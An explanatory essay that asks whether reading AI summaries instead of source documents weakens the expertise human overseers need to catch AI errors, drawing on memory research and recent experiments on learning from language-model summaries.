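# Does AI summarisation erode the expertise human overseers need to catch AI errors?

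## How relying on summaries could weaken the people who check AI

An overseer of an AI system, or checker, is a person responsible for noticing and correcting errors in what the system does or says. Examples include an engineer who approves model-written code and a government evaluator who reads a laboratory's test results before a release. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as the deliberate activity of monitoring a system and intervening when professional judgement, an agreed criterion or the law calls for it.

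Overseers learn much of what they know about AI systems from documents. A source document is an original report, test record or analysis, such as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). System cards are developers' reports on their own models, and this one describes OpenAI's risk testing of three new models and explains why the company treats all three as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. An AI summary is a language model's condensed account of one or more source documents, including answers from AI search. The worry is that overseers increasingly read summaries instead of source documents, and that this habit slowly erodes the knowledge they need to notice when an AI is wrong.

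If relying on summaries erodes reviewers' expertise, that would be a problem for scalable oversight, the family of methods meant to help people supervise AI on work they could not judge well unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the goal as supervision that stays reliable after models reach roughly human-level performance. The proposed methods still need human judgement, but they mostly change what the person judges. In debate, for instance, a person judges the arguments of competing models instead of the underlying task, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a "dependency trap" in which people want AI's help most where expert judgement is scarce, yet need human judgement to know whether to trust that help. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension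 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so these methods cannot yet be relied on to compensate for reviewers' lack of expertise.

### An invented test report

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory has built an AI agent, a model that carries out long jobs in many steps, and wants to let it run overnight on customers' servers. The safety team's test report is 200 pages long. The reviewer who must approve the release asks a language model for a summary and gets half a page, which includes the sentence "Across 1,400 runs, the testers found no serious failure." That is true, but the summary doesn't mention that the testers excluded tasks longer than an hour because of the computing cost, which they disclosed in a paragraph about method on page 143.

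The reviewer is about to approve overnight jobs based on tests that stopped at an hour. Asking how long the test tasks ran would be enough to prevent this, but what would prompt someone to ask?

It helps a reviewer to know that agents can go wrong late in a job, when later steps build on a small early mistake. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that thorough testing of multi-step behaviour costs substantially more than testing single answers. A reviewer who knows this too will suspect that testers on a budget cut the long tasks first. The reviewer also has to understand that "found no serious failure" applies only to the runs the testers did. Anyone who has designed a test, or read a lot of reports with a paragraph like the one on page 143, will read the phrase that way by habit, but a reviewer without that background will see a clean result.

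The gap will not be obvious either. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* reviews research finding that people tend to rely on the information in front of them and ignore what is missing. A cue about the missing information helps, but someone has to know enough to give it.

*To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough* (Miyake and Norman, 1978) reports a related experiment with 60 undergraduates who knew nothing about computers. Half of them first took a lesson of 25 to 50 minutes on a simple text editor. All 60 then worked through either an easy or a technical manual for a different editor and spoke their questions aloud. With the easy manual, the novices asked about an average of 15.1 concepts and the trained students 5.9. With the technical manual, the trained students asked about more concepts than the novices, 15.3 compared with 12.5.

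Miyake and Norman had predicted this reversal, reasoning that a novice facing expert material lacks the framework to form questions about it. But the gap on the hard manual is small, and is statistically clear only after correcting for how talkative each student was. Miyake and Norman also counted questions without judging their quality, and their students had the whole manual to read rather than a summary. Readers can't learn from the paper's title alone how weak the hard-manual result is, though Norman (2015), in *In memory of Naomi Miyake*, wrote that anyone who reads the title has no need to read the paper.

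### Four claims, and what would make each one false

Relying on summaries can erode oversight only if four claims are all true. The first is that overseers read summaries instead of the full text (substitution), and the second is that they learn less as a result (reduced learning). The third is that they need the knowledge they miss to catch errors (reduced detection). The fourth is that oversight depends on that knowledge, with nothing else making up for it (dependence). No known study has tested all four claims in AI overseers. The existing evidence covers them separately, and much of it comes from students, doctors and programmers.

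Summaries are not replacing source reading if overseers open source documents as often as they did before, or if they use summaries only for documents they would never have opened. Nobody seems to have measured this, so the available evidence is testimony. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" and described colleagues as depending on models "even to perceive the world". They also quote another OpenAI researcher, known as roon, who said in effect that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first one produced. Both researchers are discussing code and model output, not safety reports, but they describe the relevant habit of relying on models instead of reading the material directly, in a similar workplace.

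The claim that relying on summaries reduces learning is false if people who read summaries do as well on a later test without AI as people who read the sources. The result depends heavily on whether the two groups read the same number of documents or spend the same amount of time reading. Half a page would probably teach less than the 200 pages it summarises. But it is much less clear which group would learn more in the same amount of time, because someone who reads summaries can get through many reports in the time that one full reading takes.

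Overseers who rely on summaries could learn less and still catch just as many errors. Perhaps they forget only details they don't need for this, such as benchmark scores and the names of test suites. Gaube and colleagues treat error detection as depending on how detectable the error is, on the overseer's capability to identify it, and on whether the available interventions work. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues go further and call robust domain knowledge a prerequisite for taking over when automation fails, but they don't specify which parts of that knowledge are needed. The direct test would be to plant errors and see whether people who rely on summaries find fewer than people who don't.

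The claim that oversight depends on experts is false if a scheme works without expert overseers, or if something else catches what they miss. Some of the best evidence against the claim comes from Bowman and colleagues. They gave non-experts difficult exam questions and questions about 5,000-word stories, with five minutes per story question, too little time to read the story. Participants could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, they beat the assistant's own score by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The study was tiny, with results from four people per task on 100 questions, and it used an answer key in place of the experts who would normally grade such an experiment. But the stated hope of this research is that overseers will eventually not need the experts, which would make the claim false.

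The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan (2026) observe in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that the Act doesn't specify how those people keep their competence once AI does the routine work.

### Three harms that people confuse

Complaints about AI summaries tend to run together three problems with different remedies.

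A bad summary misinforms its reader immediately, as with the missing exclusion in the invented report. The fix is a better summariser that moves exclusions to the top.

Accurate summaries can leave their reader knowing less over time. Suppose the reviewer had spent the previous year reading a hundred AI summaries, all correct and complete, and had never seen testers decide which tasks to leave out or explain that decision in an awkward paragraph on method. When the next summary has a gap, the reviewer doesn't think to ask about task length, because of ignorance that built up over the hundred good summaries. This gradual loss of knowledge is the harm that the four claims are about.

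Reviewers may also defer to the tool despite their own doubts. A reviewer may know that hour-long tests reveal little about overnight jobs, yet sign anyway because the tool is usually right. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output over other evidence. More reading would not obviously cure it, since the reviewer already has the knowledge. Gan and Gan similarly distinguish a reviewer who defers to the aid from one whose competence has deteriorated, and both from an expert who hasn't followed the current situation.

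It matters to distinguish these harms because reducing one can worsen another. More accurate AI summaries misinform fewer people, but they also give readers less reason to open the source. Gan and Gan study the same trade-off in an economic model of an organisation that pays for both an automated checker and practice to maintain its staff's skills. In their numerical illustration, an organisation with the weakest checker catches 86.8 percent of errors on a normal day, while one with the best checker catches 99.3 percent. But the organisation with the best checker stops paying for routine practice. When its checker first fails, its staff detect 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent at the organisation with the weakest checker. Retraining closes most of that gap within ten periods. These percentages follow from assumed values and nobody has measured them in a workplace, but they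 show how staff could lose the ability to catch errors even when their organisation makes sensible decisions.

They also show why a test with the tool switched on is weak evidence of learning. Someone may perform better with an aid while learning less from the work, and only a test without the aid can reveal this.

### Experts who forget and newcomers who never learn

"Knowing less later" can mean two things. Skill decay, also called deskilling, is the loss of an ability through lack of use. Never-skilling is the failure to develop the ability at all because the aid did the work from the start. Berzin and Topol (2025), in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, introduced the two terms together in medicine, along with mis-skilling, in which people adopt the AI's errors. Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, make much the same distinction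 and call newcomers' failure to develop a skill "upskilling inhibition".

A single unaided test may not distinguish skill decay from never-skilling, since an expert who has lost a skill and a person who never learned it can both fail. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, suggests looking at how quickly their performance recovers. Memory research indicates that people relearn forgotten material faster than they learn new material, so the expert should improve faster than the newcomer. This prediction still needs testing in doctors. If it holds, a refresher course is a reasonable response to skill decay but a poor one to never-skilling.

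Seniority is also a bad guide to who is at risk. Greengrass points out that a doctor with decades of practice is a novice again when faced with a kind of case they have never worked through, and unfamiliar cases are the ones where people most want help. The same is probably true of people who review AI tests, because the tests change quickly. Someone who has read safety reports for ten years, but has read about agent tests only in summaries, may never have developed any expertise in agents to lose.

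Some of an overseer's expertise is factual, such as knowing which tests a laboratory ran and what the scores were, and a decent summary can pass on much of that. The rest is the skill of judging whether a test supports the conclusion drawn from it, which people are usually thought to gain through practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, argues that checking work takes expertise, which comes from doing the work that AI now does. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may become less able to notice a strategic omission.

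The analogy only partly fits reading. Drafting a contract forces a lawyer to make choices, but many people read 200 pages without judging any of what they read. For Greengrass, what matters is whether the person attempts the reasoning before seeing the answer. A full report lets readers do that because it lays out the method and leaves the conclusion open to doubt, while a summary mostly supplies the answer. So the argument that summaries erode judgement depends on overseers having read actively before, and some surely didn't.

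Even in medicine, where this worry has received the most attention, the evidence was thin when Natali and colleagues reviewed it. The 22 works in the systematic part of their review are interview studies, reviews, essays and opinion pieces. The reviewers concede that most accounts are speculative or fragmented, and that AI can also work as a training tool.

### The case for summaries

Nobody can read everything relevant to checking AI systems. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts 6 pages of assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 system card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which came between those two, was 120 pages long, and the software developer Simon Willison noted that this was nearly three times the length of its predecessor. At two minutes a page, a 200-page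 card takes almost seven hours to read, and it covers only one release from one developer. Agents' own logs are even harder to keep up with. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents generating intermediate output faster than anyone overseeing them can meaningfully review it.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a close reading by outside specialists, reports that other people cannot independently reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, in part because these depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks. But it is rarely possible to have a group of specialists examine a single card, and most people who learn of this finding will get it from the short article that highlights selected points of the analysis, a kind of summary people wrote for each other long before language models did.

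For many documents, the realistic alternative to a summary is reading nothing at all, so the summary is pure gain. The five-minute readers in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues did better with an unreliable assistant than alone, and an overseer with one afternoon and ten reports is in a similar position. That overseer might do better with ten summaries than with one full report, and better still with one full report and nine summaries, if they can tell which report to read in full. Making that choice requires some of the knowledge that relying on summaries could erode.

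## Memory experiments before AI: producing, recalling and rereading

Two well-established findings from memory research are relevant to whether people learn less from summaries, but neither shows that they do. People remember material better when they produce it than when they read it (the generation effect), and they retain it for longer if they practise recalling it (the testing effect). The experiments behind both findings compare reading with something more active. Working through a whole test report is still reading, so the experiments don't show that someone who does so will remember more than someone who reads half a page about it.

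### Producing a word, recalling a passage

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, tested the common belief that people learn by doing. In their first experiment, 24 psychology students went through 100 cards. Half the students saw complete pairs of words, such as "rapid" and "fast". The other half saw "rapid", the letter f and a rule (in this case, that the missing word was a synonym), and had to produce "fast" themselves. Everyone said both words aloud. On a test straight afterwards, the students who had produced the words recognised more of them and were more confident in their answers.

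Four more experiments gave the same result under other conditions, including recall tests and surprise tests. In the last experiment, students recalled 68 percent of the words they had produced and 61 percent of the words they had read.

Bertsch and colleagues (2007), in a meta-analysis also titled *The generation effect*, pooled 445 results from 86 studies and found that people remembered material better when they produced it than when they only read it, by an average of 0.40 standard deviations. That would put a typical person who produced the material ahead of about 66 percent of people who only read it. Schindler (2023) found almost the same benefit, 0.41, in experiments that used whole texts instead of word lists, and extra study time did not explain the benefit.

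The size of the effect depends on the experiment's design. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) showed that experiments exaggerate the benefit when the same person reads some items and produces others, partly because the produced items take attention away from the items they read. McDaniel and Bugg (2008) question how stable several famous recall effects are, including this one. Bjork, deWinstanley and Storm (2007) cite work on arithmetic problems in which producing the answer helped only if people used strategies for retrieving it from memory.

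A more basic limitation for overseers is that Slamecka and Graf's students already knew the word "fast". They learned only that it had been on a card, which is very different from learning how a test of an AI agent can mislead. In a recognition test that covered both words in each pair, producing a word improved memory for that word compared with ordinary reading, but not for the word printed on the card, although a later recall test gave a less clear result. If the benefit is equally narrow for reports, a reviewer who works out one conclusion independently will remember that conclusion better, but perhaps nothing else in the report.

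The research on recall used material closer to what overseers read. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) gave 120 students short passages about the sun and sea otters. The students read one passage twice. They read the other once and then wrote down everything they could remember, without finding out what they had missed. Five minutes later, students remembered 81 percent of the passage they had reread and 75 percent of the one they had practised recalling. Recall practice was ahead after two days, by 68 percent to 54 percent, and after a week, by 56 percent to 42 percent.

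In a second experiment, some students spent four periods reading a passage and got through it about 14 times. Others read for one period, getting through it 3.4 times on average, and spent the other three trying to recall it. A week later, the rereaders remembered 40 percent and the students who had practised recall remembered 61 percent, although the rereaders had been the most confident that they would remember the passage. How well someone seems to know a document just after reading it is therefore a poor guide to what they will know a week later, which is a problem for a reviewer who has to decide when they have read enough.

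Recall evidently teaches more than studying with the text in view, even when that study is active. Rereading is a weak comparison for recall, because Callender and McDaniel, in *The limited benefits of rereading educational texts*, found that a second reading of a textbook chapter rarely improved test scores. Karpicke and Blunt (2011) therefore compared recall with a more demanding task. In *Retrieval Practice Produces More Learning than Elaborative Studying with Concept Mapping*, students read a science text and then either drew a diagram of its ideas with the text in front of them or put it away and wrote down what they remembered. A week later, the students who had practised recall scored about 50% higher overall and also did better on questions that required inference. Recall also led to higher scores when the final test was to draw a diagram from memory.

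*The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention* (Rowland, 2014) pooled experiments on the testing effect and found an average benefit over restudying of about half a standard deviation. The benefit was larger when people had to recall the material than when they had to recognise it.

### Both reviewers are only reading

If one reviewer reads the 200-page report from the invented case and another reads the half-page summary, both are readers in Slamecka and Graf's classification. Both have also studied the material without practising recall, in Roediger and Karpicke's terms. The experiments suggest that either reviewer would remember more by closing the document and writing down what they could recall, but they give no reason to expect one reviewer to remember more than the other.

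Butler and Roediger's *Testing improves long-term retention in a simulated classroom setting* comes closer to AI summarisation, because one of its conditions used a summary. Students watched three art history lectures, and after each one they studied a summary of it, took a multiple-choice test or took a short-answer test. *Recent Research on Human Learning Challenges Conventional Instructional Strategies* (Rohrer and Pashler, 2010) reports that a month later the students did substantially better on material from the short-answer test than on material from the other two conditions, which did not reliably differ. Because the students had all seen the full lecture before the summary, the experiment shows that studying a summary is a weak way to revise, but it doesn't test what happens to people who never see the original.

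These findings support the claim about summaries only if people who read full documents produce and recall more as they read than people who read summaries. This could well be true. A report that describes its method before its results lets readers guess the results, and one that refers on page 143 to a decision from page 20 makes them try to recall it. Someone who skims the same report does neither. But a terse summary can also make its readers work, since they have to supply the connections it omits.

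In the 1990s, the psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow people down while they learn but help them remember later, such as recall practice and spacing study sessions out over time. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 317 experiments on spacing. Bjork's idea may seem to suggest that the difficulty of long reports is good for their readers.

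But a difficulty is only desirable if it prompts the kind of thinking that helps memory and the learner can overcome it. Forty pages of benchmark tables may only tire the reader. Spacing is a better argument for reading long documents in full, because someone who reads a report over three afternoons may meet the same limitation several times, with a night's sleep in between. A summary would probably mention it once. Whether this helps overseers is an open question, and any benefit would depend on the report repeating the limitation.

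### Full texts against summaries

Some researchers did compare people who read a full text with people who read its summary, and those who read the summary did well. Reder and Anderson (1980), in *A comparison of texts and their summaries*, used chapters from college textbooks in several fields and summaries about a fifth as long. Students who read the summaries knew the main points better than those who read the chapters when tested after 20 minutes, a week and 6 to 12 months. They also did better on questions that required combining facts, and when learning new material on a related subject.

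In a 1982 follow-up, *Effects of spacing and embellishment on memory for the main points of a text*, Reder and Anderson controlled for the time spent on each main point and still found that the added details hurt memory for the main points. In the earlier work, both groups had the same total time, so the summary readers could have spent longer on each main point, which might have explained the result.

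Mayer and colleagues found something similar in 1996 with an explanation of how lightning forms. Their summary, as Leopold (2013) describes it, was a sequence of simple illustrations of the main steps. When the illustrations had short captions, students learned the steps at least as well as they did from the full text, and could also use what they had learned to solve new problems.

Daley and Rawson (2018), in *Elaborations in Expository Text Impose a Substantial Time Cost*, point out that Reder and Anderson's 1980 summaries worded the main points differently from the chapters, so the wording could account for some of the summaries' advantage. Four other studies kept the wording the same and tentatively supported the opposite conclusion, that details help people remember main ideas. However, three of the four tested people in the same session as the reading, and all four fixed the reading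 time in advance.

Daley and Rawson designed their own experiments to avoid these problems. They took passages of about 1,100 words from psychology textbooks and asked five graduate students and professors which sentences conveyed a main idea. They lightly edited the 12 sentences with the most agreement to make a short version of about 190 words. Students read either the full passage or the short version for as long as they liked and took a test two days later. In the third experiment, they read on paper and could highlight and take notes.

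| Passage | Minutes spent reading (full / short) | Main ideas recalled (full / short) | Comprehension score (full / short) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, memory | 7.8 / 2.9 | 31% / 31% | 41% / 40% |
| Experiment 1, language | 8.3 / 3.5 | 21% / 19% | 38% / 36% |
| Experiment 2, memory | 7.6 / 3.5 | 29% / 35% | 54% / 51% |
| Experiment 3, memory | 10.9 / 6.3 | 36% / 35% | 61% / 50% |

The full passage took roughly twice as long to read as the short version, but readers remembered no more of its main ideas. Students did not learn very much from either version. Those who had read nothing answered 18 percent of the questions about main ideas correctly, and those who had read either version averaged 32 percent. Two days later, the students who had read nothing took the test again with a text in front of them. Those with the short version scored 86 percent and those with the full version 73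 percent, which suggests that the details made the main ideas harder to find.

In the first experiment, people given the short version read more slowly and reread a larger share of the text than people given the full version. This counts against the assumption that people read shorter texts less carefully. It doesn't settle whether full documents make people think harder, because rereading isn't recall practice.

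Summaries, then, don't seem to reduce learning of a textbook passage's main points. Someone who read two summaries in the time it takes to read one full passage would probably learn more main points overall. That would help an overseer who has one afternoon to read ten reports, provided that the main points are what the overseer needs.

### What a test of main points leaves out

Daley and Rawson's recall test had 12 questions, one for each of the 12 sentences in the short version. That was sensible because they wanted to know whether details help people remember main ideas. But readers of the short version had therefore seen every answer, and anything people learned only from the other 900 words of the long version earned no marks.

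In the invented report, the decision to exclude tasks longer than an hour appears in a paragraph about method. Five judges choosing the 12 most important sentences from 200 pages could easily have missed it. If a researcher had then tested the two reviewers on the main points, the one who read the summary might have scored as well as the one who read everything, or better, and might still have approved the overnight jobs.

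Details in a textbook mostly illustrate a main idea, which remains true without them. A detail in a safety report may also limit the main finding, as the one-hour cutoff does in the invented case. The textbook results may therefore not carry over to safety reports, though nobody appears to have run the same comparison with them.

These grounds are not enough to dismiss the textbook experiments, however. Reder and Anderson's summary readers also did better at drawing inferences and learning related material, which are closer to what an overseer does than reciting main points. That result would be hard to explain if summaries left people with only isolated facts. Still, combining facts that a summary contains is easier than noticing that it has left one out.

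Daley and Rawson's comprehension scores are the best sign that full texts teach something extra. In the third experiment, readers of the full passage scored 61 percent and readers of the short version 50 percent, a statistically significant difference. The paper copies and note-taking may explain the larger gap. In the other two experiments, readers of the full text scored only one to three points higher, which could easily be chance. Daley and Rawson advise caution because the comprehension test wasn't very reliable and always came after the memory test. The 11-point advantage is worth following up, but it is weak evidence because it appeared in only one of three experiments.

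*Does Writing Summaries Improve Memory for Text?* reports five experiments in which students remembered the points they had put in their summaries better than the points they had omitted. Part of that difference may arise because people tend to include what they already remember. Writing a summary was no better for memory than studying the text again, so the generation effect doesn't extend to every task in which people produce something. The students were also poor at picking out the important points, so readers' summaries may not be a reliable standard for judging machine summaries.

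These experiments show what people remember from different kinds of reading. Participants were never asked to find an error, whereas an overseer needs to use what they remember to doubt a claim that looks fine.

### Complex material and knowledgeable readers

Overseers read more complicated material than a passage about sea otters, and psychologists disagree about how well the testing effect holds up as complexity increases. Van Gog and Sweller (2015) argue in *Not New, but Nearly Forgotten* that it shrinks or even disappears. They measure complexity by "element interactivity", the number of pieces of information a learner has to consider together to understand any of them. A vocabulary list has little of it because each word makes sense alone, while a test report has a lot because the failure rate depends on the choice of tasks, the number of attempts and the definition of failure. Much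 of their evidence comes from studies of worked examples, which show students the solution to a problem step by step. Recalling or practising the solution often helped these students no more than studying further examples.

Karpicke and Aue replied the same year in *The Testing Effect Is Alive and Well with Complex Materials*. They object that van Gog and Sweller never define element interactivity in a measurable way, and so apply it inconsistently. They also list studies with complex material that the review omitted. In their view, the experiments that found no benefit used poor recall tasks, such as filling in single words or recalling immediately after study, and even the worked-example experiments show a small benefit when combined.

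The evidence better supports the reply, particularly because Karpicke and Blunt had already found a large benefit for science texts and inference questions. But van Gog and Sweller's worry about how far to generalise is fair. A few hundred words about one topic are much less complex than a system card, and an overseer who doesn't understand how the parts of a test fit together will have little to recall.

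Prior knowledge can reverse which form of instruction works best, which Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues (2003) called *The Expertise Reversal Effect*. Detailed guidance helps beginners, but people who already know the subject gain less from it and can even do worse, because they spend effort reconciling it with what they already know. McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996) found a related pattern in *Are Good Texts Always Better?* Readers who knew little about the subject learned more from a text that spelled out every connection. Knowledgeable readers understood the subject more deeply after reading a text with gaps, apparently because they had to fill the gaps themselves.

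This suggests that experts lose less than newcomers do by reading summaries. Experts can fill in much of what a summary omits, which newcomers can't, and doing so may even reinforce what they know. If so, summaries would work best for people who gained their expertise in some other way, and an organisation might see no harm from using summaries until those people left.

That is an inference from experiments on instruction, not on overseers. Daley and Rawson's results also don't fit it well. In each of their three experiments, fewer than half of the students were psychology majors, so most were presumably fairly new to the material, yet they remembered main ideas as well from the short version as from the longer one. The disadvantage for newcomers may appear only in deeper understanding, or it may be smaller than the theory suggests.

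### Remembering where to look

People might also learn less from summaries because they expect to be able to look things up again. Psychologists call this kind of habit cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid to do mental work, such as writing a shopping list instead of memorising it. Risko and Gilbert (2016) argue in their review *Cognitive Offloading* that people decide whether to offload partly based on how good they believe their memory is. Those beliefs can be wrong, so people may rely on an aid when they don't need one or fail to use one when they do.

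*Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) is the best-known evidence that computers encourage this habit. In one experiment, participants typed trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. Those who expected the statements to be erased remembered more of them. In another experiment, participants were often better at remembering which folder held a statement than at remembering the statement itself. The press soon named this the "Google effect".

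The paper's replication record is mixed. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with much larger samples, and the one from this paper did not replicate. It tested whether hard trivia questions make people think of computers, by measuring how slowly they named the colour of computer-related words. That failure has little bearing on the experiment on saving and erasing. Schooler and Storm (2021) repeated that experiment and found the memory effect only when participants had reason to trust that the computer would save their work.

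Even if the Google effect is robust, it would apply equally to both reviewers, since the full report and its summary are both saved files. AI search could still make answers so easy to get again that people put even less effort into remembering them. The experiments with language models are more direct evidence on that than the experiments with trivia statements.

Offloading can also help memory. Storm and Stone (2015), in *Saving-Enhanced Memory*, found that people who saved one file before studying another remembered more from the second. An overseer who leaves benchmark scores in a file may likewise have more attention for the method, and can look up the scores when needed. But offloading is a problem for knowledge that prompts questions, because a reviewer can search a report for the length of its tasks only after thinking to ask about it.

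## Experiments on learning from AI summaries

Several recent experiments compared people who learned from text written by a language model with people who learned from ordinary sources. The ordinary sources differed between experiments, which could explain why the results seem to conflict. People who got an AI answer about gardening wrote thinner advice afterwards than people who had read web pages, which they had to sort through themselves. But people who read an AI account of a historical strike remembered more facts than people who read a short account that experts had already condensed.

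### Web pages or an AI answer

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models versus Web Search*, ran seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants in total. In most of them, people learned about an everyday topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, using either a language model or ordinary Google links. They could search or ask questions for as long as they liked, and then they wrote advice on the topic for a friend.

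*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first four experiments. People who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They put less thought and time into their advice, and felt less ownership of it. The advice was also shorter, and different people's advice was more alike. *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) reported a similar trade-off in students' research, where language models reduced mental effort compared with search engines, but at the expense of depth.

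Melumad and Yun's second experiment, with 1,979 participants, tested whether Google users had written richer advice simply because they came across more varied material. Everyone typed a single query and received the same prepared facts, either as a series of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. The people who got the summary still did worse. In the third experiment, everyone used Google, and the only difference was whether they learned from the standard links or from Google's AI Overview, the AI-written answer that appears above the links. The people who used the AI Overview also did worse.

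So the difference doesn't come from the facts or the platform. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad attributes it to "friction". People who use links have to navigate, interpret and combine several sources themselves, whereas a language model does this for its users. That is plausible, but time could explain some of the difference. The experiments gave people one topic and no reason to carry on, and those with summaries chose to stop sooner. If they learned just as much per minute, an overseer who spent the saved time on another report might end up knowing as much or more.

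Melumad and Yun's term "shallow knowledge" covers several measures. Participants reported how much they had learned, how deep their knowledge was and how invested they felt in their advice. The researchers analysed the text of the advice to measure its length and distinctiveness. In the fourth experiment, 1,501 other people rated advice written in the third without knowing which tool its writers had used. They found the advice from AI users less informative and less helpful, and were less inclined to follow it.

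None of these outcomes is a test of recall, so someone might know ten things about vegetable gardens but write down only four because they don't much care about the task. In Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*, the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer, who was not involved in the research, says that language models reduce people's motivation to do their own thinking. If low motivation explains most of the effect, it may be weaker in overseers, who can expect blame if they approve a dangerous release. Hedrih points out that most participants were paid the same whether their advice was good or bad. However, later experiments found the same pattern with topics that mattered to participants personally.

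Even so, someone writing advice has to decide what is worth mentioning, much as an overseer has to decide what is worth asking. Most recall tests ask about particular facts instead. It could also matter that AI users gave more similar advice. Five reviewers who all read the same summary of the evidence on a new model would probably share the same gaps, whereas if each read a different part of the evidence, one might know about a problem that the others missed. But this is an inference, since Melumad and Yun studied people working alone.

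### How often people open the sources

Melumad and Yun tested a version of ChatGPT that gave live web links alongside its answers, so users could open the sources. Roughly 800 people took part, and only about one in four opened any links, according to Science News Explores. The AI users still gained shallower knowledge than people who used standard Google search. Melumad concludes that once people had the summary, they weren't motivated to look into the sources.

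This is rare direct evidence for the substitution claim, that people read summaries instead of sources. People in the Google group had to open web pages to learn much, so for most of the people who got an answer with links, the answer replaced that reading. Wikipedia's traffic suggests the same effect on a much larger scale. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) cites a recent report from Wikipedia of a substantial drop in visits, which Wikipedia blamed on generative AI.

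The figure for overseers is hard to predict. A reviewer with a release to approve has much more reason to check than a paid volunteer reading about vegetables, but a system card can take most of a working day to read, while a gardening page takes a couple of minutes. Reviewers may also open a document without reading it all, so a count of clicks would overstate how many had reached the paragraph on page 143 in the invented case.

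Oppenheimer thinks people who follow the links or check the facts would get some of the benefits of a web search, so they don't need to give up language models. That seems right, but it will be hard to confirm by comparing people who open links with people who don't, because those who open them were probably more interested in the subject to begin with.

### Taking notes, with a model or without

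The experiments on web search ended within one session. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues waited three days before testing people. They recruited 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 from seven secondary schools in England and analysed results from 344. Each pupil spent 10 to 15 minutes on each of two history passages, one on apartheid in South Africa and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis. Each passage was just under 400 words long. The researchers did not tell the pupils there would be a test.

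Every pupil studied one passage with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which could define words, explain ideas or summarise the text. For the other passage, about half the pupils took notes without the chatbot, and the rest took notes and used the chatbot. The table gives average scores three days later. Each effect size is the average difference between a pupil's two scores, divided by how much that difference varied from pupil to pupil.

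| Test (maximum score) | Notes alone / model alone | Effect size | Notes and model / model alone | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated in the passage (20) | 10.80 / 8.83 | 0.44 | 9.68 / 8.95 | 0.13 |
| Comprehension (12) | 4.89 / 4.00 | 0.38 | 4.11 / 3.80 | 0.14 |
| Free recall (50) | 5.36 / 4.32 | 0.21 | 4.20 / 4.32 | −0.02 |

Note-taking alone beat the model alone on all three tests. Combining the two beat the model alone by a small, barely statistically significant margin on the first two tests and made no difference to free recall. Pupils with only the model finished 1 to 1.5 minutes sooner on average, but time spent did not predict scores.

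This result can't show that language models harm learning, because no group simply read the passage. Taking notes makes people produce something, which usually helps memory. The results would fit the model harming learning, having no effect, or helping less than notes did. Kreijkes and colleagues left out a reading-only group because they had too few pupils and didn't want to tire them. They also expected almost any activity to beat passive reading, which would make such a group a weak comparison. They acknowledge that including one would have improved the study.

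The pupils also had the full passage in front of them throughout, so none of them were learning from a summary instead of the source. Most of them didn't use the model mainly for summaries. Of their 4,929 prompts, 749 asked it to condense the text, while 2,265 asked for further information or a deeper explanation. One pupil asked for Nelson Mandela's life story, and another asked why America was afraid of communism. The test covered only the passage, so pupils earned no marks for anything else they learned from the answers.

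A better hint of harm comes from the pupils who had both tools. Note-taking had a significantly smaller advantage over the model alone when pupils could use the model while taking notes. This comparison is between different groups of pupils, and Kreijkes and colleagues treat it as exploratory. The advantage probably shrank because many pupils stopped writing their own notes. For about a quarter of the pupils with both tools, more than 70 percent of the three-word sequences in their notes also appeared in the model's answers. This suggests that the model does harm when it replaces work the pupil would otherwise have done. A reviewer who pastes AI text into a written assessment would be skipping work in much the same way.

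The pupils' preferences conflicted with their results. Among those who tried notes and the model separately, 42 percent preferred the model and 27 percent preferred notes, with the rest undecided or indifferent. The paper's abstract says that "most" pupils preferred the model, which slightly overstates the 42 percent. Pupils in this group enjoyed the model more than notes, found it easier and thought it had helped them more. Those who compared the model alone with the model combined with notes preferred the combination, by 51 percent to 16 percent, so pupils don't always choose the easiest option.

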